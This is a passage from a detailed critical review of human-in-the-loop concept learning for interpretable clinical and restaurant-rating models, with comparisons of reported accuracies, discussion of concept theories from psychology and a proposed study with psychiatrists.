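In this model, the weight describes restaurants where people book tables, but someone who reads only f would think it shows how "mention of service" relates to the rating. They would be misled even though the concept contains no wrong word.

### The workshop version's figures

*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* reports an earlier round of the same tests, with two variants of each competing concept method and two sizes of logistic regression:

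| Model | Yelp: downstream | Yelp: concept | Psychiatric: downstream | Psychiatric: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject on features | 75.6% | 80.6% | 60.4% | 81.1% |
| Case labelling, weaker penalty | 76.4% | 73.9% | 62.0% | 54.8% |
| Case labelling, stronger penalty | 72.9% | 72.9% | 57.5% | 63.4% |
| Topic model, irrelevant topics set up in advance | 81.9% | 65.9% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
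| Topic model, irrelevant topics made from rejected words | 72.2% | 58.2% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| Logistic regression, 3 words or 9 codes | 69.6% | – | 62.1% | – |
| Logistic regression, 27 words or 61 codes | 76.4% | – | 64.1% | – |
| Neural network | 91.1% | – | 63.3% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

In the workshop version, the method again has the highest concept accuracy, but the figures are higher than in the preprint, by ten points for the restaurants. For the patients, a change of concepts could explain the difference. The workshop version uses seven concepts instead of four, and the reference lists for two of the added concepts, insomnia and overweight, have only four and five codes. These concepts probably apply to few patients, and a learned list can miss many cases of a rare condition but still give the same result as the reference list for nearly all patients.

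For the restaurants, both versions use the same concepts and word lists, so these can't explain the difference in concept accuracy. The program learns a count threshold for each concept in the workshop version, but case labelling and the better topic model, which don't use this threshold, also have higher concept accuracy in that version, by about twelve and six points respectively. This suggests that the reference labels changed, perhaps to require more than one word. A stricter label applies to fewer restaurants, which leaves fewer cases to miss. But the competitors' settings also changed, so this is a guess.

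With thresholds, the learned concept can wrongly include restaurants as well as miss them, for example when it requires only one word and the reference label requires three. The argument that every error is a missed case therefore holds only for the preprint.

The margins of error aren't comparable either. The preprint gives standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average, while the workshop version gives standard deviations, which describe how much single runs vary. With 25 runs, a standard deviation is five times the standard error, so the workshop version's margin of 2.2 points on 80.6% corresponds to a standard error of about 0.4 points.

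Lage and Doshi-Velez write in the preprint that building concepts first can improve predictions compared with a sparse regression on raw features. Their evidence is a comparison with a logistic regression that uses about three words or four codes. The preprint leaves out the larger regression from the earlier tests, whose results weaken the claim. With 27 words, that regression predicted slightly better than the method for the restaurants, and with 61 codes it was 3.7 points better for the patients.

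Even the nine-code regression scored higher than the method on the psychiatric data, at 62.1% against 60.4%, although the text accompanying the table describes the method as better. A user who wants only a short and accurate model might reasonably choose the nine codes. The argument for concepts has to depend on their meaning, because nine codes that predict well may not together represent anything a psychiatrist recognises.

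### The price of the user's veto

The workshop version also includes a variant that accepts every proposal. Comparing it with the normal method shows what the user's right to reject features costs in accuracy, and what it gains:

| Variant | Yelp: downstream | Yelp: concept | Yelp: words | Psychiatric: downstream | Psychiatric: concept | Psychiatric: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides | 75.6% | 80.6% | 8 | 60.4% | 81.1% | 27 |
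| Accept everything | 85.4% | 75.9% | 33 | 64.8% | 63.4% | 77 |

The veto lowers downstream accuracy by almost ten points for the restaurants and by 4.4 points for the patients. This accounts for more than half of the gap to the random forest for the restaurants and two thirds of it for the patients. The rest of the gap comes from other restrictions, such as the list form and the limit of ten proposals per concept.

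With 77 codes on seven lists, the variant that accepts everything even beats the neural network on the psychiatric data. Lists of codes can therefore predict this outcome quite well if any code is allowed on them.

The veto raises concept accuracy by almost 18 points for the patients but by less than five for the restaurants, even though about three quarters of the words that the variant adds for the restaurants are wrong. A wrong word doesn't always cause a wrong label. If the service list contains "garbage" but not "waiter", the service concept still applies, correctly, to a restaurant whose reviews contain both words. When a reference concept applies to many restaurants, words picked almost at random will often give the right label.

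This counts as a success under a score based only on labels, but a reader who found "garbage" listed under service would disagree. For the restaurants, concept accuracy therefore understates what the veto achieves, because it does not measure the simulated user's guarantee that every entry is in the reference list.

### Coverage

Lage and Doshi-Velez present the growing number of positive concept labels as a separate benefit, because a longer list covers patients whose doctors use a less common code for a condition. In the psychiatric data, the number more than doubles in the preprint and almost doubles in the workshop version.

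In the preprint's tests, however, coverage and concept accuracy are almost the same measure. Because a learned list can't produce a false positive, every additional positive label is correct and raises concept accuracy by the same amount. If the seeds alone labelled 15% of the patient-concept pairs as positive and the final lists labelled 32%, concept accuracy would have risen by 17 points.

The total also doesn't show which patients benefit. The possible seeds for the "female" concept include a fetal monitoring test, a pregnancy test and breast cancer screening. A list that starts with the pregnancy test and gains only other pregnancy codes could double its coverage and still miss most older women. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest that the added coverage has implications for fairness, but they did not compare the share of cases found in different groups of patients, which would be needed to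 support a claim about fairness.

### Lists written by hand

Instead of answering proposals, a user could write down the features that come to mind. Lage and Doshi-Velez simulated this by drawing random features from each reference list and measuring the model's downstream accuracy as they drew more.

The two versions of the paper report different results. In the workshop version, five random words per concept match the method on the restaurant data, and four codes match it on the patient data. In the preprint, random words never match it on the restaurant data, and matching it on the patient data takes about 50 codes for some concepts.

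The count threshold may account for much of this. Under the preprint's "any of these" rule, a concept applies to more restaurants as its list grows. Once nearly every restaurant has at least one of the words, the concept hardly distinguishes good restaurants from bad ones. If the program can raise the threshold, a long list remains useful because it can separate restaurants with many of the words from those with only a few. Mixing positive and negative words in a list would make the problem worse, since a list with both "reservation" and "manager" groups restaurants people like with ones they complain about.

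Only "female" has at least 50 codes on its reference list. The lists for anxiety, addiction and hospital visits have 11, 13 and 19, and the program stops adding codes to a concept once it has drawn them all. When the random lists reach 50 codes and come as close to the outcome as the method does, three of the four concepts are therefore complete, and the model uses about 93 of the 113 reference codes. The method uses at most 44.

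Drawing codes at random is a poor simulation of how a clinician would choose them, though. Asked for codes that indicate anxiety, a psychiatrist would probably start with ones that apply to many patients, such as generalised anxiety. A random draw is just as likely to produce a rare code. The comparison therefore probably overestimates how many codes a person would have to write down.

If the workshop figures are more accurate, naming four codes might take a clinician no longer than naming one and then answering ten proposals, which would weaken the case for the method. The method would still propose less familiar codes that a clinician forgets, but these would matter more for coverage than for prediction.

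### CLEF: explaining an existing model

The method builds a new model, which predicts less accurately than a random forest. In *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022) instead keep a random forest, which classifies patients as being at high or low risk of death, and use concepts only to explain its predictions. Their system, CLEF, explains the prediction for one patient at a time. The data come from 34,212 patients who took a treadmill stress test at hospitals around Detroit between 1991 and 2009, of whom 3,921 died within ten years.

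To explain the forest's prediction for a patient, CLEF goes through these steps:

1. It draws 1,000 cases from the training data and gives more weight to those that resemble the patient.
2. It asks the forest to classify these cases, and uses the answers as the outcome to predict.
3. It builds lists for five concepts from one seed each, with seven accept or reject proposals per concept.
4. It fits a simple model, either a logistic regression or a decision tree with at most four levels, which predicts the forest's answers from the concepts.

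The simple model has to reproduce the forest's predictions only for patients similar to this one, which is easier than reproducing them for everyone. A fidelity score replaces the predictiveness score. It estimates how well the simple model would reproduce the forest's predictions if the clinician accepted a proposal. The acceptance score is the same as in the preprint.

CLEF combines the two scores without a shortlist by looking for the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without scoring lower on the other. This avoids choosing a shortlist size, but it often doesn't determine which feature to propose. In the earlier invented example of an anxiety concept, the candidates from most to least predictive are hospital admission, other insomnia, lorazepam and clonazepam. Their acceptance scores rank in the reverse order, so all four are on the Pareto front.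 Elshawi and Al-Mallah write that CLEF selects the highest-ranked proposal from the front, but they don't explain how it ranks them.

Because each patient has a separate sample, the procedure as written also restarts for each patient. This takes 35 questions per explanation, or about 240,000 for the 6,842 patients in the test set. A simulated user can answer them all, but a clinician would want to build the lists once and reuse them. With separate lists, "hypertension" could also mean different sets of features for different patients.

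### Counterfactual explanations

CLEF also looks for a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change in a patient's concepts that would reverse the prediction. With a decision tree, it searches for the path to the opposite prediction that has the fewest conditions the patient does not meet. With a logistic regression, it switches each concept in turn and picks the switch that makes the opposite prediction most probable.

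In the paper's example, a patient is at high risk because of hypertension, obesity and dyslipidaemia (abnormal levels of fat in the blood). Without dyslipidaemia, the model would predict a low risk. The reference list for dyslipidaemia includes taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, so a patient whose cholesterol returns to normal on a statin still has the concept. To lose it, she would have to stop taking the drug, among other things. The concept lists therefore don't support reading the example as advice to treat the patient's cholesterol.

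The list also includes a body mass index above 30, as does the list for obesity and diabetes. If the learned lists match the reference lists, both concepts apply to anyone with a body mass index that high. The counterfactual patient, who is obese but has no dyslipidaemia, could then exist only if the obesity concept applied to her for another reason, such as diabetes. A search that changes each concept independently can suggest combinations that the definitions exclude.

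### Accuracy on a shorter list of features

The test again uses a simulated user, with reference lists that Al-Mallah compiled. "Downstream accuracy" here means agreement with the random forest, not with whether the patients died:

| Model | Downstream accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLEF with logistic regression | 87% | 98% |
| CLEF with decision tree | 88% | 98% |
| Concept classifiers from labelled cases | 77% | 85% |
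| Logistic regression on raw features | 67% | – |

The concept accuracy of 98% is much higher than any in Lage and Doshi-Velez's tests, but the task is also much easier. The data have 43 attributes instead of 989. Counting each repeated entry once, about one in six possible attribute-concept pairs is on a reference list, compared with one in 35 for the psychiatric codes. A seed and seven accepted proposals would be enough to complete four of the five lists: fitness (two entries), obesity and diabetes (five), hypertension (seven), and dyslipidaemia (eight).

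Most of these attributes are also easy to understand. They include age, sex, diabetes and resting blood pressure, and the reference list for hypertension contains an attribute called "hypertension". The lists already give medical cutoffs for the numerical attributes, such as LDL cholesterol above 160. A clinician can reason with many of these directly, so the study doesn't test the method on the kind of fine-grained features Lage and Doshi-Velez designed it for. It does show that the procedure can recover short lists almost completely when there are few wrong features to choose from.

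The fifth concept, "cardiometabolic", contains everything on the lists for two other concepts, "obesity and diabetes" and "dyslipidaemia", so it applies exactly when at least one of them does. A regression that includes all three would have trouble dividing the weight among them, even though Elshawi and Al-Mallah describe their concepts as guaranteed to represent different aspects. Concepts are supposed to reduce this problem with overlapping features.

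The comparison with labelled cases is also weaker than its name suggests. Lage and Doshi-Velez use "AL" for active learning, in which the program chooses informative cases to label. Elshawi and Al-Mallah use the same abbreviation, but their version leaves out that choice and trains each concept classifier on equal numbers of cases with and without the concept, with the negative ones drawn at random. This avoids the lopsided start of the earlier tests. The paper doesn't specify how many labelled cases the classifiers received, so readers can't compare the user's effort across methods.

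Two further tests measure the explanations themselves. In the first, the model being explained was a logistic regression that used at most ten features, so the correct features were known. On average, CLEF's three most important concepts recovered 93% of these features, against 89% for the classifiers trained on labelled cases. A long feature list makes recovery easier, and the cardiometabolic list alone has about twelve entries.

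The second test concerns trust but had no human participants. Elshawi and Al-Mallah changed a random 20% of a patient's features and counted the original prediction as trustworthy if the black-box model still gave the same answer. CLEF's simple models predicted whether the answer would stay the same better than the competitor did, both for a random forest and for a support vector machine, another common type of classifier. This test measures how closely the simple model follows the black box when the input changes. It does not show whether clinicians would or should trust the explanations.

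### The bias-detection study

In one experiment, Elshawi and Al-Mallah asked people to use the explanations. They altered the data so that patients with diabetes, diabetes medication and insulin appeared to be at low risk of death, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. A random forest trained on the altered data was more accurate on similarly altered test data (93%) than the original forest was on the original data (90%), so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the biased model.

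Thirty postgraduate students with basic medical knowledge saw charts for the biased and the unbiased model. The charts showed either CLEF's five concepts or the nine most important raw features from a logistic regression. To check that the participants were paying attention, the researchers asked which model was more accurate, and 25 of the 30 responses were valid. All the participants found the bias with CLEF's charts, and 80% found it with the raw-feature charts.

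It isn't entirely clear what the other charts were. The description of the experiment and the figure caption refer to the logistic regression on raw features, but the sentence reporting the 80% refers to the "AL baseline", the concept classifiers trained on labelled cases. The baseline determines whether the study compares concepts with raw features or compares two ways of learning the same concepts. The charts show nine features, which makes the regression far more likely, so "AL" is probably a mistake.

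The paper also doesn't specify whether each participant saw both kinds of chart. If all 25 did, five people found the bias only with the concepts, and nobody found it only with the features. If the two kinds of chart were equally good, all five differences would favor the same kind about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). This is suggestive but not strong evidence, so Elshawi and Al-Mallah go too far when they conclude that the explanations significantly affect people's ability to detect bias.

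The choice of bias also favored the concepts. Diabetes, diabetes medication and insulin are all on the list for obesity and diabetes, so the bias affected three of that list's five entries and could reverse a whole concept in a display of only five charts. A bias in a single entry of a long list would be harder to see because the other entries would dilute it. A display of raw features might then show it more clearly. El Shawi and Al-Mallah's 2023 extended abstract repeats the accuracy figures but omits this study.

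## How a learned concept is compared with a person's own

In the simulated tests, a learned concept counts as accurate if it gives the same labels as a reference list. A psychiatrist would want more than that, namely a concept that matches what she herself means by anxiety. There are at least four ways to measure such a match:

| Measure | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Do she and the model put the same codes under anxiety? | Ask her about each code |
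| Case agreement | Do she and the model pick out the same patients? | Have her read charts |
| Predictability | Can she tell in advance which new patients the model will label anxious? | Have her guess, then compare |
| Grouping similarity | Do the model's concepts divide up the field as she does? | Ask her which codes or patients are alike |

Accept or reject feedback works on feature agreement. The other three may improve along with it, but they don't have to.

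### Same codes, different patients

Suppose that a psychiatrist has judged all 989 codes, and that the model's anxiety list contains exactly the ones she accepted. Feature agreement is then 100%. She also reads the charts of 1,000 patients and calls 300 of them anxious:

| | She calls the patient anxious | She does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed code occurs | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| No listed code occurs | 120 | 480 | 600 |
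| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 120 missed patients have anxiety that their doctors never coded, perhaps because the doctors recorded only the depression. The 220 wrongly included patients took a sedative for another reason, such as muscle spasms. She and the list agree on 660 patients, or 66%, which is fewer than the 700 on which an empty list would agree with her.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If the list and the psychiatrist labelled patients independently at these rates, they would agree on 54% of them (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7). Kappa is therefore (0.66 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

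With the list and a patient's codes, she can predict the concept's value every time. If she knows only that the concept is called "anxiety", she will probably assume that the model agrees with her, which is true for 66% of patients. Anyone who reads f alone also knows only the concept's name, so a test of Lage and Doshi-Velez's key claim has to hide the list.

Grouping similarity concerns the concepts as a set, and a set can fail even when each concept has the correct value. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with pictures of fictional robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. One concept is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. In one version of the data, the researchers replaced it with six narrower concepts, one for each foot shape in the training pictures. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had a new foot shape. After the researchers corrected every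 concept, a concept bottleneck model classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the others. With the original foot concept, it classified 91% and 93% correctly. None of the narrower concepts grouped the new pointy feet with the pointy feet from training.

The same experiments show that average accuracy can be a poor measure of how useful corrections are. A simulated expert and a language model each gave the right value for about 80% of concepts. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

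### What a reference list can and cannot test

A simulation with a reference list tests recovery, meaning how much of a known list the program can find with the help of a user who never makes mistakes. A program that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better with a real clinician. The simulation also lets researchers compare many variants of the program against the same list without taking up anyone's time.

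Comparing a learned list with a reference list can't show whether the learned list matches a concept in someone's mind, because both have the same form and can produce the same errors. The restaurant reference list for pleasant ambiance includes "music", "neighborhood" and "atmosphere". A reviewer who complains of deafening music and no atmosphere uses two of these words. If the reference labels follow the "any of these" rule, that complaint is enough to label the restaurant as having a pleasant ambiance. A learned list that includes "music" produces the same wrong label, and the test counts it as correct.

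The reference list for anxiety includes the ICD-9 code 300.3, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, which the American diagnostic manual has classed separately from the anxiety disorders since 2013. A psychiatrist who follows the manual might reject this code, but the simulated user always accepts it.

A recovery score implies little about a real user. In the preprint's psychiatric tests, the learned and reference lists give different labels in about 22% of cases. Suppose the reference lists disagree with a psychiatrist in 20% of cases. The learned lists could then disagree with her in as few as 2% of cases, if they correct all the reference lists' mistakes, or as many as 42%, if they correct none.

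Using a list for both the learned concept and the target also favours accept or reject feedback over competing methods. A weighted regression can learn that a diagnosis is stronger evidence than a single prescription, which a list cannot express. This could help if the target were a psychiatrist's own reading of the charts, but it has no value when the target is a list.

Labels for individual cases may be no better as a reference. Skirzyński and colleagues examined the ten most common data sets for concept bottleneck models, based on 123 papers since 2020. They found subjective concepts in eight, including the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, and noisy labels in six. A stranger's label for a subjective concept describes the stranger's concept, so the labels have to come from the person whose concept is being compared.

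### Definitions, prototypes and remembered examples

Psychologists have good evidence that everyday concepts don't work like lists of criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the classical theory, on which a concept consists of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, as "bachelor" is composed of "unmarried" and "man". An "any of these" list is a looser definition, since each code on it is sufficient and no single one is necessary. But every patient is still either inside or outside the concept, and all those inside count as equally good examples of it.

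Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 members each. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two categories had no attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other four had just one each. For fruit it was "you eat it", which also applies to other foods.

Rosch and Mervis then scored each attribute by how many members had it, and each member by the sum of its attributes' scores. They called this sum family resemblance, after Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word covers may have overlapping features without all sharing one. The sums had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with other people's ratings of how typical each member was. For furniture, those ratings ran from chairs, the most typical, down to telephones.

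A list of codes fits part of this picture well, because anxious patients need not have any code in common. One can qualify through a diagnosis and another through clonazepam. But the list doesn't show how good the evidence from each code is. Rosch and Mervis relate family resemblance to cue validity, which is how often a cue occurs in a category divided by how often it occurs across all the relevant categories. If 300 patients take lorazepam and 200 of them are anxious, its cue validity for anxiety is 0.67. The "any of these" rule treats every code on the list as if its cue validity were 1.

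Rosch and Mervis's data also suggest why a user might accept a code too readily. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared only two. Rosch and Mervis think people feel sure that a category has common features, even when they can't name one, because typical examples come to mind. A psychiatrist deciding whether to accept the code for lorazepam may likewise picture a typical anxious patient and overlook the people who took it once for a scan.

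According to the prototype theory that grew out of this work, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties that members typically have. The workshop version's count threshold is somewhat similar, although it also counts repeats of a single code. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions an alternative theory, in which people store a few examples. A psychiatrist who thinks this way would compare a new patient with patients she remembers. She would have no mental list for the program to recover, and her answers about single codes would be an improvised summary.

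Prototypes explain quick judgements better than considered ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even children judge that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. A psychiatrist might similarly decide that a restless patient with a racing heart has an overactive thyroid and not an anxiety disorder. In the interview, the psychiatrist judged most codes almost instantly, whereas reading a chart leaves time for this kind of reasoning. The user may therefore think differently when judging features than when judging cases, which could explain some of the gap between feature agreement and case agreement. According to the textbook chapter *5.3 Theories of Concept Representation*, which theory fits best may depend on the context and on how people are using the category.

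### A borderline patient

A patient might have one code for nervousness and one for a lorazepam prescription in her record, while her chart shows that she worries about her son's illness, sleeps well, works full time and took the lorazepam before a brain scan. A psychiatrist might reasonably call her somewhat anxious. But both codes are on the reference list for anxiety, so the concept applies to her as fully as to someone with twelve diagnoses of generalised anxiety. With a threshold of 3, it would not apply to her at all.

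The psychiatrist might answer differently on another day if forced to say yes or no. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, had 30 students judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", in two sessions. The students agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers on clear cases, such as that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed with each other about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions.

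A person's inconsistency limits the case agreement that any method can reach. If a psychiatrist departs from her settled judgement at random in 10% of cases, her answers in two sessions will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a rule that captured her settled judgement perfectly would agree with either session 90% of the time. A list that scores 85% against her labels would therefore be only five percentage points below the 90% limit. The algorithm doesn't account for such changes of mind, since the user judges each code only once.

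Hampton reanalysed the same data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. People were more likely to include an item in a category the more typical it was, roughly as expected if they applied a similarity threshold. But there were systematic exceptions, which he traced partly to associations that affect how typical an item seems but not whether it belongs. The phrase "associated with" in Lage and Doshi-Velez's question could cause the same confusion between association and membership.

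### Intruders, names and response times

Researchers have several ways to ask people directly about learned concepts. One is word intrusion, which Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) used to test topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight online workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. Guessing would find the intruder one time in six, so a higher rate means people can see what the other five words have in common. The five words from one topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder.

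A companion task, topic intrusion, tested the topics the model assigned to individual articles. Workers read an article's title and opening sentences and saw four topics, three of which were the model's most probable topics for that article. They had to pick out the fourth. This was easy for an encyclopedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but workers' choices differed from the model's for the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

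Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The kind that was generally best at predicting unseen text did worst on both tasks given to people. How well a model predicts text is therefore a poor guide to whether people can make sense of its topics.

Word intrusion would be too easy for lists built from accept or reject feedback, though. The interview's "overweight" list, for example, had drifted towards diabetes. If a tester added lorazepam to obesity, high blood lipids, a glucose test, type 2 diabetes and glyburide, a clinician would spot it. The list would get a perfect score because its entries belong together, even though they don't belong under "overweight". Clinicians taking the test never see the concept's name, so the test can't detect a mismatch between the name and the list.

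Asking people to supply the name would detect it. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, used names to find visual properties that could help a program tell scenes or animals apart. Their program proposed ways of splitting a set of images and displayed a sample ordered from one side of the split to the other. Twenty online workers tried to name the property that changed across the display, such as "congested" or "spotted", and rated how obvious it was from 1 to 4. Parikh and Grauman counted a property as nameable if its average rating was above 3.

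About 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word for each of the 50 most obvious properties, compared with about six for the 50 subtlest. Some of the other answers may have been synonyms, but the figures suggest that people can all find a property obvious and still see different things in it. The instructions also told workers to look for a pattern in every display, so one worker's name for a property proves little unless others give the same name.

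The same test would work for a list of codes. Psychiatrists who had not built the "overweight" list could read it without its title and give it a name. If most of them wrote "diabetes" or "metabolic problems", that would show the list had drifted from "overweight".

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured predictability by timing people. A prior, in Bayesian statistics, expresses which models are preferable before anyone looks at the data. Theirs came from users. The aim was to find the model M that maximises

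p(X | M) × p(M)

where X is the data. The first factor is high for any model that passes an accuracy threshold. The second grows as people take less time to work out the model's prediction for a given case.

Each estimate of p(M) requires a small user study, so the program has to limit how many it makes. For each data set, it started with 500 sufficiently accurate decision trees. After each study, it estimated how fast people would be with the untested trees, based on their similarity to the tested ones, and used those estimates to choose the next tree. Response times fell over ten rounds with a group of machine-learning researchers. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for data on poisonous mushrooms, but at one with the fewest features for census data, so no single formula for simplicity would have picked both.

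The participants could see the tree, so their response times measure how easily people can follow a rule, not whether they agree with it. People could follow a service concept consisting only of "reservation" very quickly, even if they disagreed with it. Two of the paper's other findings are more relevant here. In simulations where one measure of interpretability was treated as the truth, ranking models by that measure on a small sample of cases could work better than ranking them by a different measure on 1,000 cases. By the same reasoning, a psychiatrist's judgement of a few dozen patients may be a better guide than a reference list applied to thousands. Lage and colleagues also found in pilot studies that crowd workers differed too much from one another to be useful, and they recommend running such studies with the people who will use the models.

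### Comparing whole sets of concepts

Researchers who study representational alignment compare two systems by the pattern of similarities within each, so nobody has to name a concept or write down a rule. To compare people with a model, they ask people to rate how alike the items in each pair are, compute the model's similarities for the same pairs, and measure alignment as the correlation between the two sets of numbers.

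Rosch and Mervis made early use of such ratings. For five of their categories, 15 people rated the similarity of every pair of words among the 20 members and the category name on a nine-point scale. A program turned the ratings into a map on which similar words lie close together. Members with stronger family resemblance tended to lie nearer the centre, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. The similarity ratings thus agreed closely with family resemblance, which was based on attributes that a different group of people had listed.

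For list concepts, the simplest model similarity is 1 if two codes share a list and 0 if they don't. Here are invented ratings from two psychiatrists for two codes on the anxiety list and two on the insomnia list:

| Pair | On the same list | Psychiatrist A (1–9) | Psychiatrist B (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety, lorazepam | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Other insomnia, trazodone | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Lorazepam, other insomnia | 0 | 6 | 4 |
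| Generalised anxiety, other insomnia | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Generalised anxiety, trazodone | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lorazepam, trazodone | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The correlation with the model is 0.88 for psychiatrist A and −0.24 for psychiatrist B, who rated drugs as similar to drugs and diagnoses as similar to diagnoses. B may understand anxiety exactly as A does but have answered a different question. The instructions therefore have to specify which kind of similarity to rate, for instance similarity in what the codes reveal about a patient's condition. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of codes. The 27 codes in the workshop version's seven lists form 351 pairs, which one person could rate in a sitting, but all 989 codes form nearly half a million.

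### A proper test of accept or reject feedback

Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that they did not test their method extensively with users. A study that did so could run as follows:

1. Twenty practising psychiatrists each read the clinical notes of 100 patients, without the codes. For anxiety, insomnia and addiction, they rate how well the concept fits each patient and then answer yes or no.
2. Two weeks later they judge 20 of the patients again, which shows how consistent they are.
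3. Each psychiatrist spends half an hour on each of three methods: answering proposals, writing a list by hand and labelling further patients. She uses a different concept for each method, so that proposals she has seen can't help her write a list. The pairing of concepts and methods varies between psychiatrists.
4. She and a colleague who did not take part in step 3 see only the names and weights of the finished concepts, and predict which new patients each concept will apply to. They then repeat the task with the lists or fitted rules in view.

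Equal time is a fairer basis for comparison than an equal number of answers, because a chart takes longer to judge than a code. The analysis should report missed patients separately from wrongly included ones, and clear cases separately from borderline ones. Disagreement about the woman with the brain scan matters little, but a list has failed if it misses patients whom the psychiatrist rated as plainly anxious. With 100 charts, an agreement rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the results for one psychiatrist would be rough, but the average over twenty would be fairly precise.

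None of these steps directly tests whether someone can safely read f alone. To test that, researchers would fit f twice, once with the concept values from the lists and once with the psychiatrist's own yes-or-no labels, and compare the weights. This takes many more charts. With 400 patients, split about evenly by both anxiety and outcome, the weight for anxiety would have a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish the interview model's 0.589 from zero but not from 0.3. At five minutes a chart, one psychiatrist would need 33 hours to read them all, so a study could do this for perhaps one concept and a few psychiatrists. If the weight vanished or changed sign when her own labels replaced the list, then reading f alone would have misled her, however carefully she had judged each code.

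## What studies with people show

In *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, Lage and Doshi-Velez describe trying their method with one real user, a practising psychiatrist who had experience evaluating machine-learning models. Lage ran the session over Zoom. She explained how the program defines concepts and gave the psychiatrist a short practice task. In the main task, the program made ten proposals for each of three concepts they had agreed on beforehand: insomnia, anxiety and overweight. The psychiatrist answered in a command-line tool.

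The psychiatrist could answer most proposals almost instantly "because it fits a mental model". The exceptions were borderline features such as group psychotherapy for anxiety. Anxious patients attend group therapy, but so do patients with many other conditions.

Besides the seeds, the final lists contain one feature for insomnia, four for anxiety and five for overweight. The psychiatrist therefore kept about one in three proposals, close to the two in seven that the simulated user accepted. Under insomnia, the program made many irrelevant suggestions, including "other dyschromia", a disorder of skin colour. The psychiatrist didn't mind because they expected the program to explore, but a clinician who had never evaluated such a system might be less patient.

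One interview can show that a specialist can do the task and that borderline features come up in practice, but it can't show how many psychiatrists would find the decisions easy or face borderline cases. Nobody asked a second psychiatrist to judge the same 30 proposals, or asked the first one again a week later. The participant was also talking to one of the system's designers, which makes polite answers more likely. Lage asked at the end whether the suggestions had produced any new insights, but the paper does not report the answer.

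### The time it takes to judge a code

The interview did not measure how long the answers took, so the evidence on speed comes from other work. In Raghavan and colleagues' study, people judged words much faster than documents and could pick out more than half of the most useful words. After one minute of labelling words, Druck and colleagues' method could tell posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs with 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling whole posts gave only 77%.

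These results are old and concern relevance to an outcome, not membership in a concept. Posts about computers also contain many words that reveal the answer.

Two recent medical projects allow a rough comparison of codes with charts. Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms* that four trained reviewers spent 100 hours on the charts of 100 patients. These reviewers also checked about 115 recorded measurements per patient, so a psychiatrist deciding only whether a patient is anxious would need less than an hour per chart.

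Aslam, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *An automation framework for clinical codelist development validated with UK data*, built code lists for 214 conditions, with about 14,000 codes in total. Their software automatically approved the more than 80% of codes that an established library already listed under the same condition. Clinicians reviewed the rest in four one-hour meetings. They had at most 2,800 codes to review, including nearly 1,200 that the library lacked, so they spent an average of between 5 and 12 seconds on each.

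Aslam and colleagues put the total clinical time at seven to nine hours, but they count each meeting once, even though four experts attended. The work took about 20 person-hours, which is still very little for 214 conditions. At 12 seconds per proposal, a psychiatrist could answer ten in two minutes.

The program's speed also matters. Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, compared three interactive topic models that responded to users' changes in different ways. Participants most disliked slow updates, followed by programs that did not carry out a change as requested. Accept or reject feedback largely avoids both problems, since the next proposal takes about two seconds and an accepted feature always joins the list. In a separate study of an email classifier, Renner found that people became frustrated when they saw explanations but could not give feedback.

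### How far clinicians agree about codes

If clinicians disagree about which codes belong to a condition, a list that suits one may mislead another. Researchers working with British primary care records have studied this most closely.

Watson, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying clinical features in primary care electronic health record studies*, asked general practitioners to judge codes for shortness of breath. A text search produced 78 candidate codes, and the researchers removed 29 that clearly did not fit. Six of these, such as "transobturator tape", had matched only because they contained the letters "sob", an abbreviation of shortness of breath. At least two doctors then independently marked each remaining code as "definitely include", "uncertain" or "definitely exclude".

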